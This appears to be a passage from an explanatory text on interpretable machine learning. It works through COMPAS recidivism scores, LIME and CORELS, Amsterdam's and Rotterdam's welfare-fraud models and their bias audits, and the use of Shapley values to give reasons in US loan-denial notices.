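Two months before the ruling, ProPublica had published an analysis of scores from Broward County. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 people with their criminal records over the next two years. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of a new offence, COMPAS was right about 65% of them. Its errors differed by race:

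| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of those who did not reoffend with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score means about the same thing for both groups. The last row supports that claim, but both sides can be right. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when reoffence rates differ this much, a score that is equally reliable for both groups will usually produce unequal error rates. Anyone with the scores and criminal records can measure these disparities without knowing the formula.

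ProPublica also claimed that race predicts the score even after accounting for other factors, and this claim does depend on the formula. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression that uses race, sex, age group, number of prior crimes, type of charge and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether someone gets a medium or high score. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior crimes and does not reoffend, the regression predicts an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is black. This is the source of ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

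The regression is a surrogate model for COMPAS, and Rudin objects to treating its reasons as COMPAS's reasons. Suppose a secret score rates everyone under 21 as high-risk and ignores race, while the surrogate's only inputs are race and whether a person is under 25. If 60% of the black defendants under 25 are under 21, compared with 40% of the white ones, the surrogate will match the score more closely by putting a positive weight on being black. Its predictions will be right on average, but that weight will wrongly suggest that the score uses race.

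ProPublica's regression used three broad age groups and left out most of the 137 COMPAS questions. Race could therefore have a positive weight because it stood in for many other things, or because COMPAS uses race, and the regression cannot distinguish these cases. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries of a model's predictions instead of explanations. ProPublica's finding is correct as a summary, since black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were similar on the few variables in the regression.

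### LIME: a surrogate for one case

A surrogate may do better if it only has to imitate the model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this principle. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or the entries in a defendant's record.
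2. Make many altered copies, for example 5,000, by deleting words or changing entries at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of only 0.02.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K of the parts, choosing its coefficients to make this sum as small as possible:

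Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for the copy and g(z) is the linear model's. The K coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that its part raised the output.

LIME can expose a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post included words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

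Because LIME samples at random in step 2, two runs on the same case can name different inputs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested this on artificial data with eight inputs. A decision tree divided the cases into six regions, and in each region three known inputs determined the answer. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region. The chosen inputs varied between runs. In three of the regions, LIME mostly picked the inputs that the tree had used to divide the data and missed the ones that mattered locally. For one of these cases, drawing the copies from a range a tenth as wide recovered the right inputs. But a user with a real black box doesn't know the right inputs, and so can't tell which width to choose.

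Outsiders cannot run COMPAS on altered copies, so step 3 is impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS's risk labels from twelve columns of ProPublica's data, and applied LIME to the forest. This time the results were stable, with LIME selecting the same five inputs over 50 runs on each of two high-risk defendants: juvenile felonies, prior crimes, days in jail, race and age. Zhang and colleagues call these explanations trustworthy and think COMPAS probably uses demographic information.

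The stability shows that LIME describes the forest consistently, but it does not support that conclusion about race. The forest is a stand-in for COMPAS that had data on race but not the answers to most of COMPAS's questions, so it could have used race as a substitute for those answers, like the surrogate in the invented example. Even direct access to COMPAS would not remove all doubt, because a developer can build a model to mislead explanations of this kind.

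### Finding the best short list

The other response to a secret score is to replace it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model short enough to memorise could predict as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, learns a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules that a reader applies in order until one fits. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

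R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule must correct more than 0.5% of the training cases to be worth adding.

The difficulty is the number of possible lists. For the Broward County data, the program had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five.

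CORELS avoids checking most of them by building lists from the top down. Later rules apply only to people the earlier ones did not cover, so they cannot correct earlier mistakes. R for any list that begins with a given unfinished list is therefore at least the share of people the unfinished list already misclassifies plus the penalty for its rules. Suppose the best complete list so far has R = 0.350, and an unfinished list of two rules already misclassifies 34.5% of people. Every list that begins with those two rules has an R of at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard them all at once.

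Further bounds shorten the search. The program drops any rule that covers less than a share λ of the cases, because such a rule would add more to R than it could remove by reducing errors. When several unfinished lists contain the same conditions in different orders, it keeps only the best order. It also counts errors that no list can avoid, which occur when people with identical records had different outcomes. When no candidates remain, the program has proved that no other list has a lower R on these training data, with these conditions and this λ. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute for Broward County. Ordinary decision-tree programs choose one question at a time and give no measure of how far their result is from the best one. Rudin and colleagues have since extended the approach to small decision trees, called optimal sparse trees.

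This is the list for rearrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times on 6,907 records, each time holding back a different tenth for testing. The resulting rule lists were right in 66.5% of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. Random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and logistic regression did not differ significantly from the lists in accuracy either. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 54% of the time.

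The comparison somewhat favours the rule lists, because CORELS trained on Broward County records and COMPAS did not. The comparison also reduces COMPAS's ten levels to a yes or no. Still, it provides no evidence that COMPAS's 137 questions improve predictions beyond what age, sex and prior offences provide. Every method was wrong about roughly one person in three.

When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, none of the optimal lists included it. The lists still had uneven errors much like those of COMPAS, wrongly predicting rearrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. A reader can see why from the rules, which depend on youth and prior offences. The black defendants in these data were on average younger and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Such a disparity can therefore arise without race as an input, but COMPAS is a different model, and its disparity may have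 a different cause.

Loomis had 12 earlier arrests and would probably have met the third rule, so a readable model might not have given him a better result. But his lawyer could have questioned whether four offences is a sensible threshold, or whether old offences should count.

Some courts and many hospitals use another readable form, the sparse integer risk score, which gives a few whole-number points for each risk factor. The idea goes back to a parole score from 1928. The RiskSLIM program learned a five-item score that predicts arrest within three years of release. The score adds points for factors such as prior arrests and being 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Unlike the rule list, the score distinguishes a person just above the threshold for predicting arrest from one far above it.

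### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin uses COMPAS to argue that courts, hospitals and other institutions should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. The argument rests on doubts about fidelity and on how people use a score. Judges have to combine the score with facts it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, but a judge who doesn't know this may assume that it does. If staff mistype 1% of the answers on 130-question forms, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, and defendants cannot tell whether an error changed their score. The company profits from the secrecy, while defendants serve any extra prison time that errors cause.

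Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

One objection to the rule is that companies will not develop models they have to give away. Rudin accepts that it could reduce industry's participation if governments applied it too broadly, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model. The objection that people will manipulate a formula once they know it has little force against the rule list, since defendants cannot change their age or their past offences. It is a better argument for hiding a questionnaire about friends and money, though defendants can guess which answers look bad even without seeing the formula. Rudin also concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build,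 but considers this minor compared with the consequences of a flawed decision.

The most serious objection to Rudin's argument is that for some tasks no readable model is accurate enough. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that could explain any model partly because many of the best ones were not interpretable. The objection covers more tasks now than when Rudin wrote, because the newest black-box models lead the benchmarks even on tabular data, as the pneumonia section described. It does not apply to COMPAS, whose accuracy a list of three rules can match. The case for a readable model therefore has to be made task by task, and Rudin's weaker proposal would produce the evidence for it.

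Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Explanations* that researchers still disagree about how often accuracy and readability conflict. In a small trial, they also asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. From the ten most predictive inputs, they kept the five that people understood best. The models stayed accurate, but Rossberg and colleagues have yet to test whether users understand the resulting explanations better.

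### Many models, nearly equal accuracy

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate readable models exist for many tasks. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. This set can be large when data are limited and noisy, because many different models fit the data about equally well. A large and varied set probably contains some simple models, but someone still has to search for one, and the search may fail. One sign of a large set is that very different algorithms perform equally well, as they did on the Broward County data.

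Users can also choose among the models in the set. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that produces many nearly optimal risk scores within minutes, so experts can pick the one that best fits their knowledge. Two of its scores for breast cancer had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on the same test patients. One subtracted two points for an oval lesion, while the other left out oval shape and added a point for being 45 or older.

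Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. In three of the ten training runs, CORELS added a rule that predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with three priors is therefore low-risk under the printed list and high-risk under the longer one, because the two lists were trained on different records. Angelino and colleagues also trained a list that uses only age and prior offences, and its accuracy was also similar to that of COMPAS. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. A 19-year-old man with no record is high-risk under the printed list and low-risk under this one. Because these two lists have similar accuracy, a court would have to decide on other grounds whether being young and male should be enough for a high-risk prediction.

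## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: auditing a readable model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Unlike the maker of COMPAS, which kept that model's formula secret, the city gave journalists the model itself, which was simple enough in form to read. A live pilot in 2023 still went badly, and the city ended the project. Lighthouse Reports (a non-profit newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of Smart Check in June 2025.

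A caseworker reviews each welfare application in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay the applicant's payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the main article.

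The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. In one document, the city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

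### The inputs, and why the city wanted a readable model

Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's code and technical documentation. Its report *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one readable term per input, as in the pneumonia case. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications or benefits. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, also mentions income and housing situation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

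The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also tried to avoid proxies, which are inputs that indirectly reveal such characteristics. For example, a postcode can reveal ethnic background.

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the public had learned in 2019 that the national government used an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) presents explainable models as one way to reduce such risks, because developers can see how the model reaches its results.

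Staff were also supposed to use the explanations. Smart Check only gave advice, and showed which data had led to that advice. One enforcement officer then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision. An officer who can see that assets raised the score knows to look at the assets first. The city also planned training to stop staff from trusting the model too readily.

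### What outsiders could inspect

Lighthouse Reports sent the city a public records request in January 2023 and received the material immediately. The journalists had several versions of the model, so they could make up an applicant and see how the model would score them.

The journalists could not test for bias this way. A bias test needs real applicants' scores, their nationality or sex, and the results of their investigations, and European privacy law prevented the city from sharing those records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead wrote the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The results covered sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, for the model before and after the city tried to correct its bias.

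The arrangement required trust, because the city could have supplied false numbers. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of this, but the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases. Some results for the corrected model also differed from the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

Before the pilot, three of the city's advisers approved the project: its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, also reviewed the project but did not approve it.

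### Doubtful labels

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using their outcomes to label each case as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. It consulted Sennay Ghebreab, who heads the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam. He warned that past decisions carry biases. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled one ethnic group more often, the model could learn that this group makes more errors.

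An EBM's graphs don't reveal this problem. The graph for the number of addresses shows how many points a fourth address adds, but not whether the people with four addresses had done anything wrong. Doctors could compare the asthma term with what they knew about asthma. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the number of addresses relates to errors in welfare applications, so a distorted term would be much harder to spot.

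### Four ways to count wrong flags

In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

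The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
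| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not needing investigation that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of those flagged who did not need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants do worse in the last. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

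The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data had the label "investigation-worthy". As with COMPAS, a difference like this makes it hard to equalise every measure at once. The whole table also depends on the labels. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants too harshly, some flags counted here as correct were wrong, and the model was more biased than the table suggests.

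### Reweighting the training data

Nationality was not an input to the model, so the city could not remove the bias by setting a nationality term to zero. The bias came from other inputs that correlate with nationality. The city therefore reweighted the training cases. Among people labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for everyone else.

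Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as about 0.83, both groups have 50 labelled cases. Swapping the two weights for unlabelled cases gives each group 50 of those too. After retraining, an input's link to nationality adds less to its influence on the model's predictions, because nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

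This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the last row of the table widened, and so did the gap for full-time parents, whom the model had already been more likely to flag wrongly. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so this emerged only in the journalists' audit.

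Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had argued in a letter to officials that reweighting by nationality might make the model fair to migrants on average but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The result for parents is a different case, but it supports his general concern that correcting one bias can leave others that nobody has looked for.

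### The live pilot

The pilot took place in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was supposed to lead to fewer investigations, but it led to more. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A rough calculation can assume that half the training cases had the label, that 7% of real applicants need investigation, and that the two populations are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. Multiplying these odds by 0.07/0.93 = 0.075 gives the odds for real applicants, 0.096, or a probability of about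 9%. Under these assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to need investigation.

This error was easy to correct, either by raising the threshold or by subtracting about 2.6 from the model's constant. The change in bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases reversed those of the first version and matched the caseworkers' pattern.

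One possible reason is that the model was trained on data about people the city had already chosen to investigate but was then used to score everyone who applied, and patterns in the first group may not hold in the second. Chance may also have contributed. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean 146 women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in twelve. The real counts may differ, but a pilot of this size could not measure such gaps precisely.

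Readability was little help to the auditors. They could see every term of the model, which stayed the same between the test and the pilot, but the applicants changed. The only way to find out how the model would treat the new applicants was to try it on them and count the errors, which would also have worked with a black box.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

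The Participation Council had opposed the project long before there were pilot results. Its feedback had persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, an objection that would apply even to an unbiased model. De Zwart also thought the project was illegitimate because it used data on past behaviour to judge people whose future behaviour nobody can predict.

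A better explanation or appeals process may not persuade such critics. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly, and the people affected still rejected the technology.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. The comparison with caseworkers is fair, but it doesn't justify using this model, which was no more accurate than they were and led to more investigations.

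Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a black-box model, built with the boosted-tree program XGBoost, to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. Its data included officials' impressions of a person's assertiveness and professional appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a two-year effort to obtain the training data, model file and code. The journalists then found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The city told them it had never tested for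 such bias.

El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, a five-member committee convened by the non-profit Algorithm Audit, concluded in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023) that XGBoost could not be meaningfully explained to citizens. They thought the city could only tell people that a certain number of trees had selected them for their age and another number for their housing, which nobody could contest in practice. The committee wanted reasons such as "your age is between A and B and you have housing type C". An EBM only partly provides such reasons, since it can give the points for each fact but the decision depends on their total.

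Access mattered more than readability for finding bias. Journalists found bias in Rotterdam's black-box model once they had the files. In Amsterdam they had a readable model but still needed the city to run tests on its records. Readability matters more to an applicant who wants to dispute a particular reason.

### Calls for a halt in 2026

In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. Ghebreab co-chaired the subcommittee responsible. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. In June, Amnesty International went further and demanded a ban on government risk profiling (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

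In a UvA interview, *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), Ghebreab recommends random checks instead, or full checks where possible, and says research shows that random checks are at least as effective. Amsterdam's figures make me doubt that this holds everywhere. Somewhat under half of the cases caseworkers selected led to a finding, while only about 3% of all applications are fraudulent. Counting honest mistakes would raise the 3%, but random checks would probably still disturb many more people for each problem found. They do give everyone the same chance of being checked. El Aazani and colleagues recommend running some random checks alongside any profiling to monitor it for bias. In Amsterdam, such checks would also have provided labels for people no caseworker had suspected.

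The committee also considered profiling less risky when its purpose is to help people, but keeping help separate from the search for abuse can be difficult. Since 2022, the national benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and it offers them personal guidance. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on December 5 that the agency was still using the algorithm without having registered it, so citizens could not check how it works. In 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit had found serious flaws, including that staff who look for abuse could read the notes from parents' guidance conversations.

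## Loan denials in the United States: splitting a score among its inputs

The committee that reviewed Rotterdam's welfare model thought nobody could meaningfully explain a boosted-tree model to citizens. Some American lenders use such models to decide on loans, and the law requires them to give reasons when they deny an applicant.

### The duty to give reasons

The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. A lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice that states its specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Typical reasons are "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", both from the regulation's sample form.

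*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the law nor the regulation defines a principal reason well. In practice, lenders give at most four. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken either over people at or slightly above the passing score or over all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods, and Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether firms use either of these.

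The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. However, the notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". Inaccurate reasons defeat both purposes of the notices. Congress wanted them to teach people where their credit was weak and, according to Shanklin and colleagues, also expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate.

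In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued Circular 2022-03 on decisions made by complex algorithms. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) summarises it as a reminder that lenders owe applicants an explanation even if an algorithm made the decision. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of methods that only approximate their models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not pick reasons from the sample form unless those reasons accurately reflect the decision.

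The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not affect the statute, the regulation's notice requirement or the official commentary. A 2026 rule removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B but kept the notice requirement. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer specifically instructs them to validate post-hoc explanations.

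### Sharing out a gap of 100 points

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a low income and uses most of their credit card limit. The lender's model gives this applicant a score of 600, where higher is better. The table shows the model's scores for other combinations of the two inputs.

| | Low card use | Moderate card use | High card use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | 700 | 690 | 660 |
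| Low income | 680 | 640 | 600 |

The lender compares the applicant with a baseline, an approved customer who has a higher income and low card use and scores 700. The applicant scores 100 points lower. Low income alone would reduce the baseline score by 20 points, to 680, and high card use alone would reduce it by 40, to 660. The other 40 points are lost only when low income and high card use occur together, so the lender needs a rule for dividing them between the two inputs.

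The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game, divides such joint effects equally. So income gets 20 + 20 = 40 points and card use gets 40 + 20 = 60.

Averaging over the possible orders gives the same answer. Changing income first lowers the score by 20 points. Changing it after card use lowers the score from 660 to 600, a drop of 60, so the average for income is 40. Changing card use lowers the score by 40 points if it changes first and 80 if it changes second, for an average of 60.

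For n inputs, the Shapley value of input k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest do not. The second bracket is the effect on the output of adding input k to S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets containing one input, and 1/3 when S contains both other inputs.

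### Why this rule and no other

Shapley proved that only one rule meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an input that never changes the output gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, an input's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

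The proof breaks the gap into effects that each appear only when every input in a particular group is present. The example has three of these: 20 points for income, 40 for card use and 40 for the pair. The null player condition gives inputs outside a group none of its effect. Symmetry and efficiency require the group's members to share the effect equally. Additivity requires each input's total to be the sum of its shares, so only one division satisfies all four conditions.

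The conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but they don't establish that the inputs with the largest shares are the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use raise the model's risk measure by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever the other inputs are. The Shapley value assigns 2 units each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But correcting the card use figure alone would lower the risk measure by 4 units, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were a mistake in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

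Ranking inputs by how much the score would change if only that input were changed has the opposite weakness. As with the two-sign patient, if either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice.

### SHAP and the missing inputs

A model needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) requires a way to fill in the inputs outside S. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fills them in with other people's values and averages the model's outputs. It can do this in two ways, and both can cause problems in a credit notice.

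The conditional version averages over people who resemble the applicant on the inputs in S. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the model uses only one of them. Knowing either input reveals the model's output, so the conditional version splits the attribution equally between them. A lender could then tell an applicant that the refusal depended on an input the model never used, although the commentary allows lenders to cite only factors actually scored.

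The interventional version draws the missing values from the population regardless of the inputs in S. An input that the model doesn't use then always gets zero, but the method runs the model on records that could not exist, such as a card with a $5,000 limit, a $4,000 balance and 10% of the limit in use. The training data may contain nothing similar.

The number of sets is another problem, since n inputs have 2ⁿ of them. Twenty inputs have about a million sets, and several hundred inputs have far more than any computer could test. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore test only a sample of the sets and estimate the rest.

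### Why TreeSHAP is fast

TreeSHAP, a 2018 method for tree ensembles, computes exact Shapley values without listing every set of inputs. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, so by additivity TreeSHAP can explain each tree separately and add the results. Within a tree, whether an applicant reaches a given leaf (an end point with a fixed output) depends only on the inputs in the questions that lead to it. A tree with four levels of questions has at most 16 leaves, and reaching each one depends on at most four inputs, even if the model uses hundreds.

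The calculation is simplest when the program compares the applicant with one reference customer. Suppose a leaf adds w to the output. For each input on the path to the leaf, the program checks whose value satisfies the path's conditions on that input. Let a be the number of inputs for which only the applicant's value satisfies them, and b the number for which only the customer's value does. The program can ignore inputs for which both values satisfy the conditions. If neither value satisfies the conditions on some input, no mixture of the two records reaches the leaf.

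A mixed record reaches the leaf exactly when it has the applicant's values for all a inputs and the customer's values for all b. Counting the orders in which this happens gives the Shapley values directly. Each of the a inputs gets

w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b inputs gets

−w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

For example, if w = 0.3, a = 2 and b = 1, two inputs get 0.05 each and the third gets −0.1. The three amounts add up to zero because neither the applicant nor the customer reaches this leaf. An ensemble of 500 such trees has at most 8,000 leaves, which a computer can process almost instantly. The original version of TreeSHAP handles missing inputs by weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it, but it saves time for the same reasons.

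### From a score gap to a notice

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted a variant called Baseline Shapley to credit refusals. The researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It replaces the averaging in SHAP with a single approved reference, as in the example of the 100-point gap:

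1. Choose an approved reference, which can be a real applicant or a constructed profile.
2. Calculate the gap between the refused applicant and the reference, preferably in log-odds of default.
3. Build every mixture of the two records and run the model on each.
4. Calculate the Shapley value of each input from these outputs.
5. Report the inputs with the largest shares of the gap as the reasons.

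With six inputs, this takes only 64 runs of the model. Nair and colleagues argue that LIME's local surrogates are unsuitable here because an approved applicant may differ too much from the refused one for a straight-line approximation to fit.

Splitting a score is trivial for a generalized additive model, the readable type of model used for pneumonia risk. Each input's share is its points for the applicant minus its points for the reference. If the model also has pairwise terms, as an explainable boosting machine does, the lender must still divide each pair's effect between the two inputs. A readable model therefore removes most of the difficulty with joint effects, but the lender still has to choose a reference.

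### Another reference, another reason

Suppose the lender in the example instead compares the applicant with an approved customer who has the same higher income but moderate card use, and who scores 690. The gap is now 90 points. Low income alone lowers the score by 50 points, to 640, and high card use alone lowers it by 30, to 660. The remaining 10 points are a joint effect and are split equally, so income gets 55 points and card use gets 35.

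| Reference customer | Gap | Share of income | Share of card use | Leading reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low card use (700) | 100 | 40 | 60 | Card use |
| Moderate card use (690) | 90 | 55 | 35 | Income |

Both rows use the same model and applicant, and the arithmetic is correct in both. The applicant's card use is closer to the second customer's than to the first's, so it explains less of the score gap with the second customer. Low income also lowers the score more at moderate card use than at low card use.

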